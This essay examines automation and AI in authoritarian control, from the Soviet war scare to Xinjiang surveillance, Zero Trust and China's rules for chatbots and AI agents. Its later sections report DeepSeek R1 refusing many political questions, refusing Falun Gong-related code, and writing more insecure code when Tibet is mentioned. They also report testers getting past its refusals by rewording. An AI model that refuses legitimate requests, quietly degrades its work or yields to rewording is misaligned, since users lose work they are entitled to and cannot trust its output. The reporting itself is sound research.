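NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in its exercise Able Archer from 7 to 11 November 1983. The Soviet Union had watched earlier versions of the exercise but reacted much more strongly to this one. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended other air force flights in the region from 4 to 10 November, and moved some nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. The board concluded that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an attack, and criticized American intelligence estimates from 1984 for dismissing such fears as propaganda. But it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge. American intelligence had not detected the large-scale mobilization it expected before a war.

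Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects the idea that Able Archer nearly caused a war. He finds that Warsaw Pact observers of the exercise were calm and that Project RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. Documents from 1984 support his claim about RYAN. A note from the Stasi (1984), the East German security ministry, records talks that August about a new KGB system for detecting preparations for a first strike. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) dates from November. The computer model may well have been running in 1983 while the system for collecting warning signs was still incomplete.

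Soviet leaders had reasons for fear that did not depend on a computer. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Soviets calculated would cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. The board also cited American intelligence simulations suggesting that only a fraction of Soviet strategic forces would survive a surprise attack. It believed the surviving forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads Soviet plans required. The board could not determine how much the program influenced the Politburo's thinking, and it found no link between the program and military operations.

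The score probably mattered most inside the KGB, where it reinforced an assumption that few senior officers would question. The alarm had faded by mid-1984, when officers in London and Moscow noticed that instructions about RYAN had become a ritual. The program's score was then close to its lowest acceptable level, so Soviet leaders should have been more frightened than ever if it had controlled their judgement.

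### The Party and the Chinese army

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the army of the Communist Party. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands it. Throughout the PLA, political commissars share authority with military commanders, and Party committees make important decisions collectively. This makes it harder for any one officer to turn his unit against the leadership, but it also slows the unit down.

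PLA doctrine holds that future wars will be faster and "intelligentized", meaning that AI would combine information from sensors, compare courses of action and help commanders choose among them. The PLA also doubts its commanders. For about a decade its newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", a list of failings that includes an inability to judge a situation or make operational decisions. Software that recommends a plan could make up for a weak officer. It could also strengthen political control, because superiors could compare its recommendation with what the officer did.

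In 2025 Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined AI-related contracts that the Chinese military had awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found that private firms and civilian universities were supplying the technology alongside the state's arms manufacturers. The military therefore depends partly on engineers outside its chain of command.

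In 2024 Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese military experts had many doubts about whether the PLA had the data, sensors and networks that military AI needs, and whether commanders could trust its output. Their opinions may not match official policy. Even so, a commander who cannot explain a recommendation will find it hard to defend before a Party committee. China's civilian rules for AI agents raise the same problem of who is responsible for a machine's decision.

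Nuclear warning creates the opposite incentive. Imbrie and Buchanan report that some analysts argue American planners worry more about false alarms, while Chinese planners worry more about missing a real attack, because China's arsenal is smaller and slower. A warning system that uses AI to avoid missing attacks would probably produce more false alarms. The Soviet Union faced the same tradeoff with its warning satellites, and in 1983 it depended on Petrov to recognize a false alarm.

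### The 2024 statement on human control

On 16 November 2024 Xi and the American president, Joe Biden, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, but China had not. Two months before the meeting, China had declined to endorse a document on military AI, drafted at a summit in Seoul, that contained similar language.

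The statement covers a narrow part of nuclear command and does not mention the systems that detect an attack, assess an enemy's intentions or recommend a response. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would have complied because an officer in the bunker made the final decision. VRYAN would also have complied because it only produced a score. An automatic trigger like Surikov's would have violated the statement, unless a government argued that switching the system on counted as the human decision.

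The two leaders also set up no means of verification, and neither government can easily inspect the other's nuclear software. Later diplomacy has not produced a way to verify compliance. In February 2026, both countries declined to support a declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, though about a third of the governments there supported it. The Lima statement has some value because it gives officials in both countries a public commitment to cite against anyone who proposes a fully automatic system.

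### Do rulers automate because they distrust their officers?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2016 that autocracies might find autonomous weapons especially attractive because a leader who fears that soldiers will disobey or overthrow him could rely on fewer of them. Democracies also have reasons to automate, such as avoiding casualties.

Armed drones offer a partial test across countries. In 2020 Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann published a study of which countries had sought and acquired them since the 1990s. Non-democracies became more likely to do so after 2011, which fits the argument. But Horowitz and his colleagues linked the change to China's entry into the export market, since China would sell to governments that the United States refused. Most armed drones also have human pilots on the ground, so buying them does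 not show that a ruler wants to replace his officers' judgement.

The Soviet record only partly supports the argument. Soviet leaders distrusted their officers enough to keep the codes that unlocked nuclear missiles themselves. These locks prevented officers from launching without permission but made no decisions. When engineers offered a machine that would decide whether to launch, the high command apparently preferred to rely on a few officers in a bunker. Locks may give a ruler who fears disobedience most of the protection he wants, without the risk that an automatic system will start a war.

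Xi has shown little trust in his generals. Since 2023 he has removed the leadership of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, along with two former defence ministers. He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, lost his post in 2025, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general. Such distrust could make automation more appealing, but it also extends to the officials who buy military equipment. Li Shangfu, one of the two ministers, had previously run the department responsible for that equipment, and the Party expelled him for corruption.

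## Policing citizens and policing officials by algorithm in China

The Chinese leadership distrusts many of its civilian officials as well as its generals, and it distrusts parts of the population even more. Party and police agencies have built software to look for suspects among both officials and citizens. The software combined records from many databases and produced lists of people for officials to investigate. In Xinjiang, the authorities detained or interned most of the people on one such list within a week. In Hunan, several local governments switched off a system that was catching their own employees.

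### The Xinjiang platform

Xinjiang, in far western China, has about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Since late 2016 its government has sent many of them to "political education" camps in a campaign against what it calls terrorism, separatism and extremism. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the camps held up to one million people. The authorities relied heavily on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system built by a state-owned military contractor, to choose whom to investigate.

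Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app. The researchers had no password but could reconstruct many of the app's forms and menus. The central system remained "largely a black box".

The platform took data from cameras (some with facial recognition), checkpoints, visitor registers at housing estates and devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones. It also drew on electricity use, petrol purchases and parcel deliveries. Officials collected the rest by hand. The region had sent 200,000 of them to visit households since 2014, and the app had fields for a person's height, blood type, car colour and much else, all linked to the national identity number.

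Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to turn this data into flags using simple conditional rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate the driver". The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including people who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", households that used an abnormal amount of electricity, and people who seldom used their front door. It also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

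Leaked bulletins from the regional Party committee describe two similar searches, either of which a competent database clerk could have run. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) counts at least 4,122 who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same identity card.

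*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which catalogues surveillance systems in many countries, nevertheless classes the platform's surveillance component as AI because of the companies that developed it. The two descriptions are compatible if machine learning recognized faces and number plates while simple rules determined which behaviour was suspicious. An officer could therefore understand why the platform had flagged someone but not check whether the flagged behaviour had anything to do with violence. Human Rights Watch thought that in many cases it clearly did not. The platform was opaque more because it was secret and large than because of its mathematics.

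### From a flag to a camp

An officer received a flag on his phone as an "investigative mission". If someone had been abroad for too long, for example, the officer had to question that person or the family about the destination, the reason for the trip and any foreign contacts. If he found the traveller, he also had to search the traveller's phone. He then recorded on a form whether he considered the activities suspicious. Formally, this was decision support, since an official investigated each case and reached a conclusion.

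The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 |
| Criminally detained | 706 |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 |

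These figures add up to 419 fewer than the total, and the bulletin does not explain the difference. By the end of the week, the authorities had interned or detained 67 percent of the people flagged. The Irish Times' *China Cables* interprets the last group as people the authorities still meant to detain, which would bring the share to about 90 percent.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the bulletins in 2019. According to ICIJ, the Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Inkyfada, an ICIJ media partner, reported that James Mulvenon, an expert on authenticating classified Chinese documents, called them "very authentic" and said they matched every official template he had seen.

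Officers had little reason to clear anyone. Many of the cases they could not resolve that week involved people who had moved away, phones registered under false names, or identity documents belonging to the dead. Faulty records could easily have explained these cases, but the committee called hard-to-check cases "risks within risks" and ordered more effort. The app logged where officers were and scored them on the tasks they completed. One official lamented that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. Failure could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the campaign also detained officials suspected of disloyalty.

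Officers had the formal power to override a flag but would have taken a personal risk by using it. An officer could expect blame for clearing someone who later turned violent, whereas sending a harmless person to a camp followed the rule in official documents that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". The platform was only part of the cause of the internments, because the region's leaders had already decided to intern people on a huge scale. Without the platform, they might have found the names through informers and village officials.

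The committee made some allowance for its own employees. It listed public officials and university students as "difficult to handle". If a check found nothing wrong with an official, he was to settle the matter with his employer and write a guarantee, a procedure the bulletin does not include for farmers.

### Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Party's disciplinary bodies built another system to catch corrupt officials, which its researchers called Zero Trust. Chen (2019) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that the system could search more than 150 protected government databases.

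Zero Trust mapped the connections among officials, their relatives and their friends, and then looked for events such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract. It estimated how likely each event was to involve corruption and alerted the authorities if that likelihood exceeded a set level. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had built the road it had received money for. Disciplinary officials had spent many hours labelling unusual records to train it.

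One of the researchers told Chen the system could quickly identify a corrupt official but was not very good at explaining how it had done so. Inspectors therefore found its alerts harder to understand than police in Xinjiang found theirs, but the inspectors also treated the alerts more cautiously. Zhang Yi, a disciplinary official in Ningxiang, Hunan, said that his agency used the results only as a reference and that humans always made the final decision. He said the purpose was to save officials at an early stage of corruption.

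Zero Trust had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Officials whom inspectors had found guilty of misconduct thus fared much better than the thousands of people in Xinjiang who were sent to camps without a criminal charge.

The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country's administrative area. They were relatively poor and far from the centres of power, and another researcher said the aim was to avoid large-scale resistance from officials, especially the most powerful ones. Even so, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan, switched the system off. Zhang said that agencies still using it were under "enormous pressure". In Xiushui county, Jiangxi, a disciplinary official said that no officials had been willing to provide data, though they usually gave in to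 "a bit of pressure". Some officials also objected that no law authorized a computer to read sensitive databases. According to Chen's account, they were correct, although the objection also suited anyone with something to hide.

The numbers do not clearly support Chen's headline, which suggests that local governments got rid of Zero Trust because it was too efficient. Between 2012 and 2019 the Party disciplined more than 1.4 million people nationwide, and 1 percent of that is 14,000, well above Zero Trust's 8,721. The comparison is rough, because remote counties may employ fewer people and some may have joined the trial late. But it suggests that local officials may have disliked something other than the number of cases. A human inspector can quietly drop an investigation as a favour, which is harder once a system connected to the central disciplinary bodies has recorded an alert. The researchers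 gave a vaguer explanation, that local governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". None of these governments responded to Chen's questions.

Soviet ministries had resisted OGAS for a similar reason, since it would have let outsiders read records the ministries controlled. The Hunan governments could resist more easily because the system was already running on their territory and they could turn it off. The researchers saw little hope of a national rollout.

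### From Zero Trust to the 2026 guidelines

The central leadership has kept promoting digital tools for policing officials. In January 2025 Xi Jinping called for more tools against corruption, and the Party's main disciplinary commission stressed the use of big data. A year later the commission again promised a digital system of inspection. In *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Yang Zekun (2026) reports that disciplinary bodies are building data centres and platforms to supervise how officials use their power.

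Some local inspectors have also started using commercial language models. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, a March 2025 commentary from a graduate school in Singapore, describes how inspectors in Suihua, in the northeast, used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to search old-age subsidy records. The search showed that three dead people were still receiving payments, and the investigation led to corrupt officials. In another case, DeepSeek's model took 72 hours to trace bribes through 20 shell companies, a job that would have taken about three months by hand.

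The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes a case in Zhejiang province in which an AI system flagged possible misconduct in the tendering for several public projects. In January 2025 inspectors detained Feng Jiang, who administered state-owned assets. They found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of the tender review committees. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Wang Rongfei of the local anti-corruption agency said there were too many tenders for people to examine, so inspectors followed leads from the data step by step. The story comes from a state television series about corrupt officials, whose producers had no reason to include cases in which the software was wrong.

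On 10 February 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and seven other agencies issued national guidelines on AI in public bidding. *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding* (Zhu, 2026) reports that they describe 20 uses, from drafting a tender to supervising the result. AI should find requirements that unfairly exclude competitors, detect collusion among bidders and help to evaluate bids. Selected provinces and cities were to start in 2026, and the rest of the country was to expand its use of AI by the end of 2027. The commission's spokesperson described the goal as "AI-led review with human assistance", which is closer to delegation than Zero Trust as Zhang describes it. For suspected crimes, though, the guidelines call only for AI to find clues and provide a "reference" for the authorities.

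The central government has only partly overcome local resistance. National agencies now set the timetable, so a county will find it harder to drop the technology than it was to leave a trial. But the agencies achieved this by requiring less monitoring. The guidelines cover tenders, whereas Zero Trust could be used to examine the savings and purchases of officials' families. The software may never detect an official who can keep a contract out of open tender or who takes bribes for something else. There is also no sign that Beijing has revived Zero Trust nationally.

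None of these accounts describes a formal exemption for senior officials. In practice, an official's safety depends on who receives the alerts. Party inspectors receive them and answer to the Party's leaders, so they could hardly act on an alert about those leaders. The designers of Zero Trust also kept the trial away from the most powerful officials. Lower-ranking members of the elite have no such protection. RSIS lists former ministers and generals among the campaign's targets and cites a count of 56 high-ranking officials under investigation in 2024, but it does not credit AI with catching them.

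Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, is a better test because investigators did use data analysis in his case. They compared his business relationships with project documents and personal connections, and a court sentenced him to 14 years. Yang Zekun's account shows that the analysis helped prove the case, but it doesn't show that software selected Li as a suspect, and people may still make that choice entirely by themselves.

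### The red health codes of 2022

During the Covid pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people a green, yellow or red code on their phones. The colour could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or leave home. Large technology companies, including Alibaba, helped run the system. People sometimes received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

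In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province faced a run after a corruption scandal. Depositors planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest, and local officials reportedly stopped them by remotely turning their health codes red. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes this as the clearest case of political manipulation of the codes.

Officials, not an algorithm, made this decision. They overrode the system's output to mislead everyone who relied on the code. A guard at a railway station could not tell a depositor's red code from a sick person's, so he would have enforced both. The system's opacity therefore helped the officials who could change its output. If the codes had come with reasons that the guards could check, the deception would have been harder.

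The manipulation could also have hurt the central government. People who protest against a corrupt bank give Beijing information about local government that local officials may prefer to hide. By keeping them at home, officials in Henan could have worsened the dictator's dilemma while appearing to preserve order. But the manipulation became public, and depositors protested in Henan that July.

### How repression spoils training data

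A machine-learning system must be trained on examples of dissent to detect it, but people who fear punishment do not write what they think. Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested the idea. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. He examined how well AI could learn to censor from such material. Accuracy fell as repression increased, and fell most during political crises. Adding more Chinese posts made almost no difference, but adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, who could write more freely, improved accuracy significantly.

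The crisis result matters most to a ruler because he most needs the censor to work during a crisis. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, quoted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, people reveal their true preferences in a crisis. The model then has to classify language it has rarely seen. In November 2022, for example, protesters against Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper. A model trained on earlier posts would have learned to associate blank paper with offices and schools.

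Foreign data is only a partial remedy. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so uncensored Chinese text is scarce. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, adds that the puns and code words people use on Chinese platforms differ from political discussion abroad. Human censors therefore still make the final judgement in ambiguous cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, sees some hope in these limits, but his own example shows how quickly the authorities can respond. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing whether people might live to 150. Discussion of the subject rose on Chinese platforms until censors suppressed it. A joke about immortality that one user sent a colleague on WeChat, a messaging service, never arrived.

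Repression thus seems to delay automated censorship more than disable it. A delay could still matter during a protest that spreads from city to city in a few days. The problem may have eased since Yang's experiment, because many newer language models are trained on text from around the world, including the kind of uncensored writing that improved his results.

His finding also applies less directly to Xinjiang. The platform there collected records of movement, electricity use and phone ownership, which people cannot falsify as easily as opinions. They could stop carrying a smartphone, but the app classed people who had done so as suspicious. This made evasion riskier, but it would also have flagged anyone whose phone had broken.

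### Too many alarms or too few

Even with honest data, someone has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the system raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who may then turn against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are rare. Suppose that a city has one million people and 100 of them are real threats. With invented but plausible error rates, the police could choose between two thresholds:

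| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real threats caught | 90% | 40% |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 5% | 0.1% |
| Real threats caught | 90 | 40 |
| Real threats missed | 10 | 60 |
| Innocent people flagged | 49,995 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a threat | 1 in 557 | 1 in 26 |

If an officer needs half a day to check each flag, the checks take about 25,000 days of work at the low threshold and 520 at the high one. Checking takes away much of the speed that made the system attractive, but if police skip it at the low threshold, they will punish tens of thousands of innocent people.

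The low threshold catches 50 more threats but flags about 49,000 more innocent people, or 980 for each extra threat. A ruler should choose it only if missing one threat would harm him more than wrongly flagging 980 people. How much a false alarm harms him depends on who is flagged. In Xinjiang the authorities acted as if wrongful internments did them almost no harm, since the victims had no court, newspaper or patron to turn to. A wrongful corruption case removes an official whom the government needs to run a county and who may have powerful friends. This could explain why the authorities have used alarms much more cautiously against officials than against Uyghurs, even where the software is more advanced.

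Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove the dilemma because it only moves the point at which the errors appear. They are right that some trade-off will remain, but a better system can make it much less severe. If the police could catch 90 threats while flagging only 0.1 percent of a million innocent people, they would have 1,090 people to check, and about one in twelve would be a threat. A government that could do this would have little reason to care about the remaining errors.

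Their argument also depends on how much resentment false alarms cause. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) likewise finds that mass screening for rare targets must produce many false alarms. It also asked people how many they would accept when the authorities screened travellers, and acceptance was surprisingly high. Being flagged on a journey is far less serious than being sent to a camp, but the result suggests that governments can make many errors without causing much resentment if each one does little harm.

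Anastasopoulos and Lian predict "threshold whiplash," in which governments keep tightening their systems at sensitive moments and then suddenly loosen them after a backlash. They cite the end of China's Covid restrictions as an example. Protests spread in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced its biggest relaxation since the pandemic began. But the restrictions were also straining the economy, and officials were describing the latest variant as less severe, so the government might have abandoned them even if the health codes had made no mistakes. In Xinjiang, after a week full of unresolved cases, the June 2017 bulletin carried an order to investigate harder.

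### Unrest and purchases of facial recognition

Local governments readily bought systems for watching the public. *AI-tocracy*, a talk by David Yang on his research with Martin Beraja and other colleagues, drew on data about China's facial-recognition companies and their government contracts. It reported that governments bought more AI for public security after local unrest, and that higher spending on it reduced later unrest.

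The increase in purchases is easier to establish than the effect on unrest, since a government that buys cameras after a protest may also arrest the organizers or meet some of their demands. But if the effect is real, the calibration dilemma has more limited implications, because police can use facial recognition to identify people who have already attended a protest without predicting which of a million residents will attend the next one. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at identifying known suspects than at finding unknown ones. They also think that people stay quiet partly because they overestimate what the cameras can do, an advantage governments could lose when the systems visibly fail. In Iran, cameras that detected women without the compulsory headscarf did not stop women from defying the rule.

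The purchases also helped the companies that sold the technology to the police. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) reports a related finding by David Yang and his colleagues that states like China may have a decisive advantage over democracies in developing facial recognition. The companies therefore had a growing market and an interest in expanding it, while Zero Trust had to rely on disciplinary officials to defend it against the governments it was used to investigate.

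## China's rules for language models and AI agents

A language model poses a problem for a state that censors, because it gives millions of people answers that no official has approved. The Chinese government therefore makes companies test chatbots for political reliability before releasing them. It has been more permissive towards AI agents, and its ministries want them in factories, government offices and courts, despite warnings in official documents that such systems could escape human control.

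### Political tests before release

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, issued by seven agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Services for the public must uphold "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also submit a security assessment and register the service. Companies and research institutes that only use a model internally are exempt.

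A technical standard from February 2024, which became a national standard the following year, explains how a company should test its model. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. It also prepares two lists of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on one list but no more than 5 percent of those on the other, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore cannot pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

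Testers judge the answers because neither they nor the company can follow how the model produced them. East German planners had wanted to treat factories as black boxes too. A model that just met the 90 percent standard on a sample of questions would still give about 100,000 unacceptable answers to a million similar ones. Companies reduce that number with separate filters, which block a question or delete an answer while the user is still reading it.

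Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, reproduces an essay by ChatGPT that counts 748 registered services at the end of 2025, plus 435 applications built on registered models. The tests have evidently not closed the market, though the count leaves out how many companies gave up and how long the others waited. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and less to address privacy, discrimination and jobs.

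### What censorship costs

In a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. This may be because they were trained on text from a censored internet. But responses differed less between questions in Chinese and English than between Chinese and American models, which suggests that developers also restricted the Chinese models deliberately.

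In January 2025, Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, reported that DeepSeek's R1 model refused to answer about 85 percent of the company's 1,360 test questions. This much higher rate is compatible with the earlier result because Promptfoo chose questions it expected the model to refuse. The company also found that small changes in wording were often enough to get an answer.

In tests reported by the American security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, a copy of R1 wrote programs with security flaws in response to 19 percent of neutral requests. The share rose to 27.2 percent when the researchers added that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45 percent of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer.

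DeepSeek had no obvious reason to want its model to write bad code for Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Party's line had accidentally taught it to work badly when certain subjects came up. An engineer at a state power company in Tibet could easily ask for code that mentions the region, so the flaw could harm the government whose rules encouraged the training. The finding covers only one model, and DeepSeek has since released newer ones.

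Censorship does not seem to have made R1 worse in general. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions on about 300 censored topics, and its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. Retraining might not repair damage that filtered data had done earlier, but R1 was already among the strongest models of its time. The measured harm is mostly limited to political topics and to other work that happens to mention them.

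China's leadership needs to know about unrest, but a censored model may omit the same facts when answering officials in Beijing as when answering the public. An agency could run its own copy without the public service's filters, but some restrictions are in the model itself, so the agency would have to retrain it to remove them, as Perplexity did.

### Three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. The sixth of its 38 points asks for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

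- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorizes them
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

The user keeps the right to know about decisions of the last kind and the final say over them. The agent must not go beyond what the user has authorized.

The three agencies did not assign any specific decisions to these groups. Geopolitechs lists some that still need sorting, such as making payments, deleting files, submitting government forms and approving loans. A company could, for example, let a purchasing agent compare prices by itself, require it to ask before paying, and leave signing contracts to a manager.

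The usefulness of a final say depends on how many decisions a person has to review. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 applications a day and gets 20 wrong. An official who reviews them all in eight hours has 29 seconds for each. If he reviews only the 50 most doubtful cases, he has almost ten minutes for each, but he can catch only the mistakes among those 50. Even if those cases include half of the mistakes and he finds every one, ten wrong decisions a day go out without human review. He can reverse them later only if somebody notices the mistakes.

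It is also unclear who the user is in a government office. It could be the citizen applying for a permit, the clerk handling the application or the department that bought the agent. The Opinions seem to be written for consumer products, where one person gives the instructions and bears the consequences. A clerk with the final say might use it to help a friend, which is the kind of discretion the central government has been trying to reduce. If the department had the final say, the clerk could be unable to correct an obvious mistake.

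Other points would let the state see more of what agents do. The agencies want to explore platforms where agents register a digital identity, and ways to make agents' actions traceable in important settings. The resulting records would help engineers find out why an agent failed, and could help the police find out what its owner had asked it to do. The same measure could therefore strengthen both control over the system and political control. The agencies also encourage information departments and content platforms to develop agents for moderation and "public opinion guidance".

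### What legal force the Opinions have

Accounts differ on how strict the Opinions are. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, says they require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The relevant passage in the translated text calls for work on security tools that would improve this ability, and contains no deadline or penalty.

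Because the Opinions are a policy document, a regulator cannot fine a company merely for ignoring the sixth point. China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formally issued rules to create penalties. For sensitive sectors and key industries, the Opinions direct regulators to determine where companies may use agents and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls "in accordance with laws". Regulators need other legislation to enforce these measures. The 2023 rules already apply to any agent that offers generated content to the public. For everyday entertainment and office work, the agencies mostly want companies to assess themselves and platforms to police their own users.

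The Cyberspace Administration could have chosen a stronger instrument for AI agents. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, by Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that studies AI safety, describes a binding regulation on AI companions. The regulators decided to wait on agents. In the Opinions, they call for faster research into laws and ethical standards, among other things.

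Companies still have reason to take the Opinions seriously, because the agencies that wrote them also approve the companies' products. Policy papers can also become obligations quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that the standards committee TC260, which works under the Cyberspace Administration, published a safety framework in September 2024 and a draft list of the standards needed to implement it in January 2025. By October 2025, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect.

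### What the adoption targets count

The Opinions implement the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The plan aims for 70 percent adoption of "next-generation intelligent terminals, agents, and other applications" by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These are often described as targets for AI agents alone, but terminals can include phones and other devices. Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026) uses the same broad wording for the 2030 target.

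The targets do not specify whether the percentages refer to people, companies or devices. If 80 percent of people owned a phone with an AI assistant but only 5 percent let an agent carry out tasks for them, China would have passed the 2027 target by the first measure and be far short of it by the second. According to the state security minister, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, which is about 36 percent of the population. Neither target specifies what share of government decisions agents should make.

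Local officials have to show progress to their superiors, so even a loose target affects them. Buying phones and chatbots is easier than reorganizing an office around an agent, and under a vague definition both count equally. Soviet ministries responded to a similar demand by installing thousands of computer systems that mostly did bookkeeping.

On 2 December 2026, the housing ministry and other authorities issued guidelines on AI in urban governance. Xinhua reports that the guidelines call for specialized models and agents, and for datasets on housing, construction and city facilities. The ministry will also choose pilot cities and build a network to monitor cities' "vital signs". Local governments may seek venture capital and other private funding for this work, which would save Beijing money but make cities more dependent on outside suppliers.

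### AI in government offices

Local governments began installing DeepSeek's models within weeks of the release of R1 in January 2025. In February the Futian district of Shenzhen announced 70 "digital employees" for 240 kinds of task, such as correcting official documents and sorting residents' requests. The district said that these programs cut the time needed to check documents by 90 percent and made errors in fewer than 5 percent of cases. It also gave each program a human "guardian" who is responsible for it.

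The central government responded in October 2025 with guidelines that limit large models in government to an assisting role. Under the guidelines, officials should check the models' output and avoid entering state secrets into unclassified systems. Counties should generally use computing power and models from higher levels of government instead of building their own. This saves money and may make a system harder for a county to abandon than Zero Trust was in Hunan.

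Some local systems already make some decisions themselves. People's Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026) describes street cameras in Yingzhou, a district in Anhui province, that detect unauthorized vendors. The system first plays a request to move over a loudspeaker, and if the vendor stays, it assigns the case to a nearby officer. The software therefore decides where the officer goes next and which vendors he never hears about, though he still decides what to do about the vendor. A mistake does little harm, since an officer who finds no vendor can leave.

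In Suyu, a district in Jiangsu province, AI assistants answer residents' questions, sort their complaints and forward them to neighbourhood workers. If the software classes a complaint about corruption as a question about school enrolment, the right person may never see it. Whoever configures the software could also misdirect complaints on purpose to gain power, much as Tang eunuchs did by sorting an emperor's messages.

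These tools also spread without a central plan. People's Daily praises an official in Beijing's Miyun district who used an AI model to write a flood-control program in about a month for just over 20 yuan (around three dollars). The program displays rainfall, areas at risk of landslides and the relocation of residents. The Soviet leadership could decide whether to build OGAS because only the state could pay for it, but a program this cheap doesn't need anyone's approval. The official who wrote it with AI may be unable to explain all of its code.

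### Judges remain responsible

China's Supreme People's Court declared in December 2022 that AI must not replace judges, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI output only as a reference and remain responsible for their decisions. Users may stop using a court's AI tools at any time.

The courts have nevertheless adopted AI on a large scale. In June 2024 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a system that assists with 85 steps of a case, from filing to drafting documents. Other courts have used DeepSeek's models since 2025 for tasks such as legal research and summaries. The Opinions of May 2026 propose agents that assist throughout a case, for example by reviewing evidence and generating legal documents. Judges may come to approve such drafts too readily, as Niu expects officials to do.

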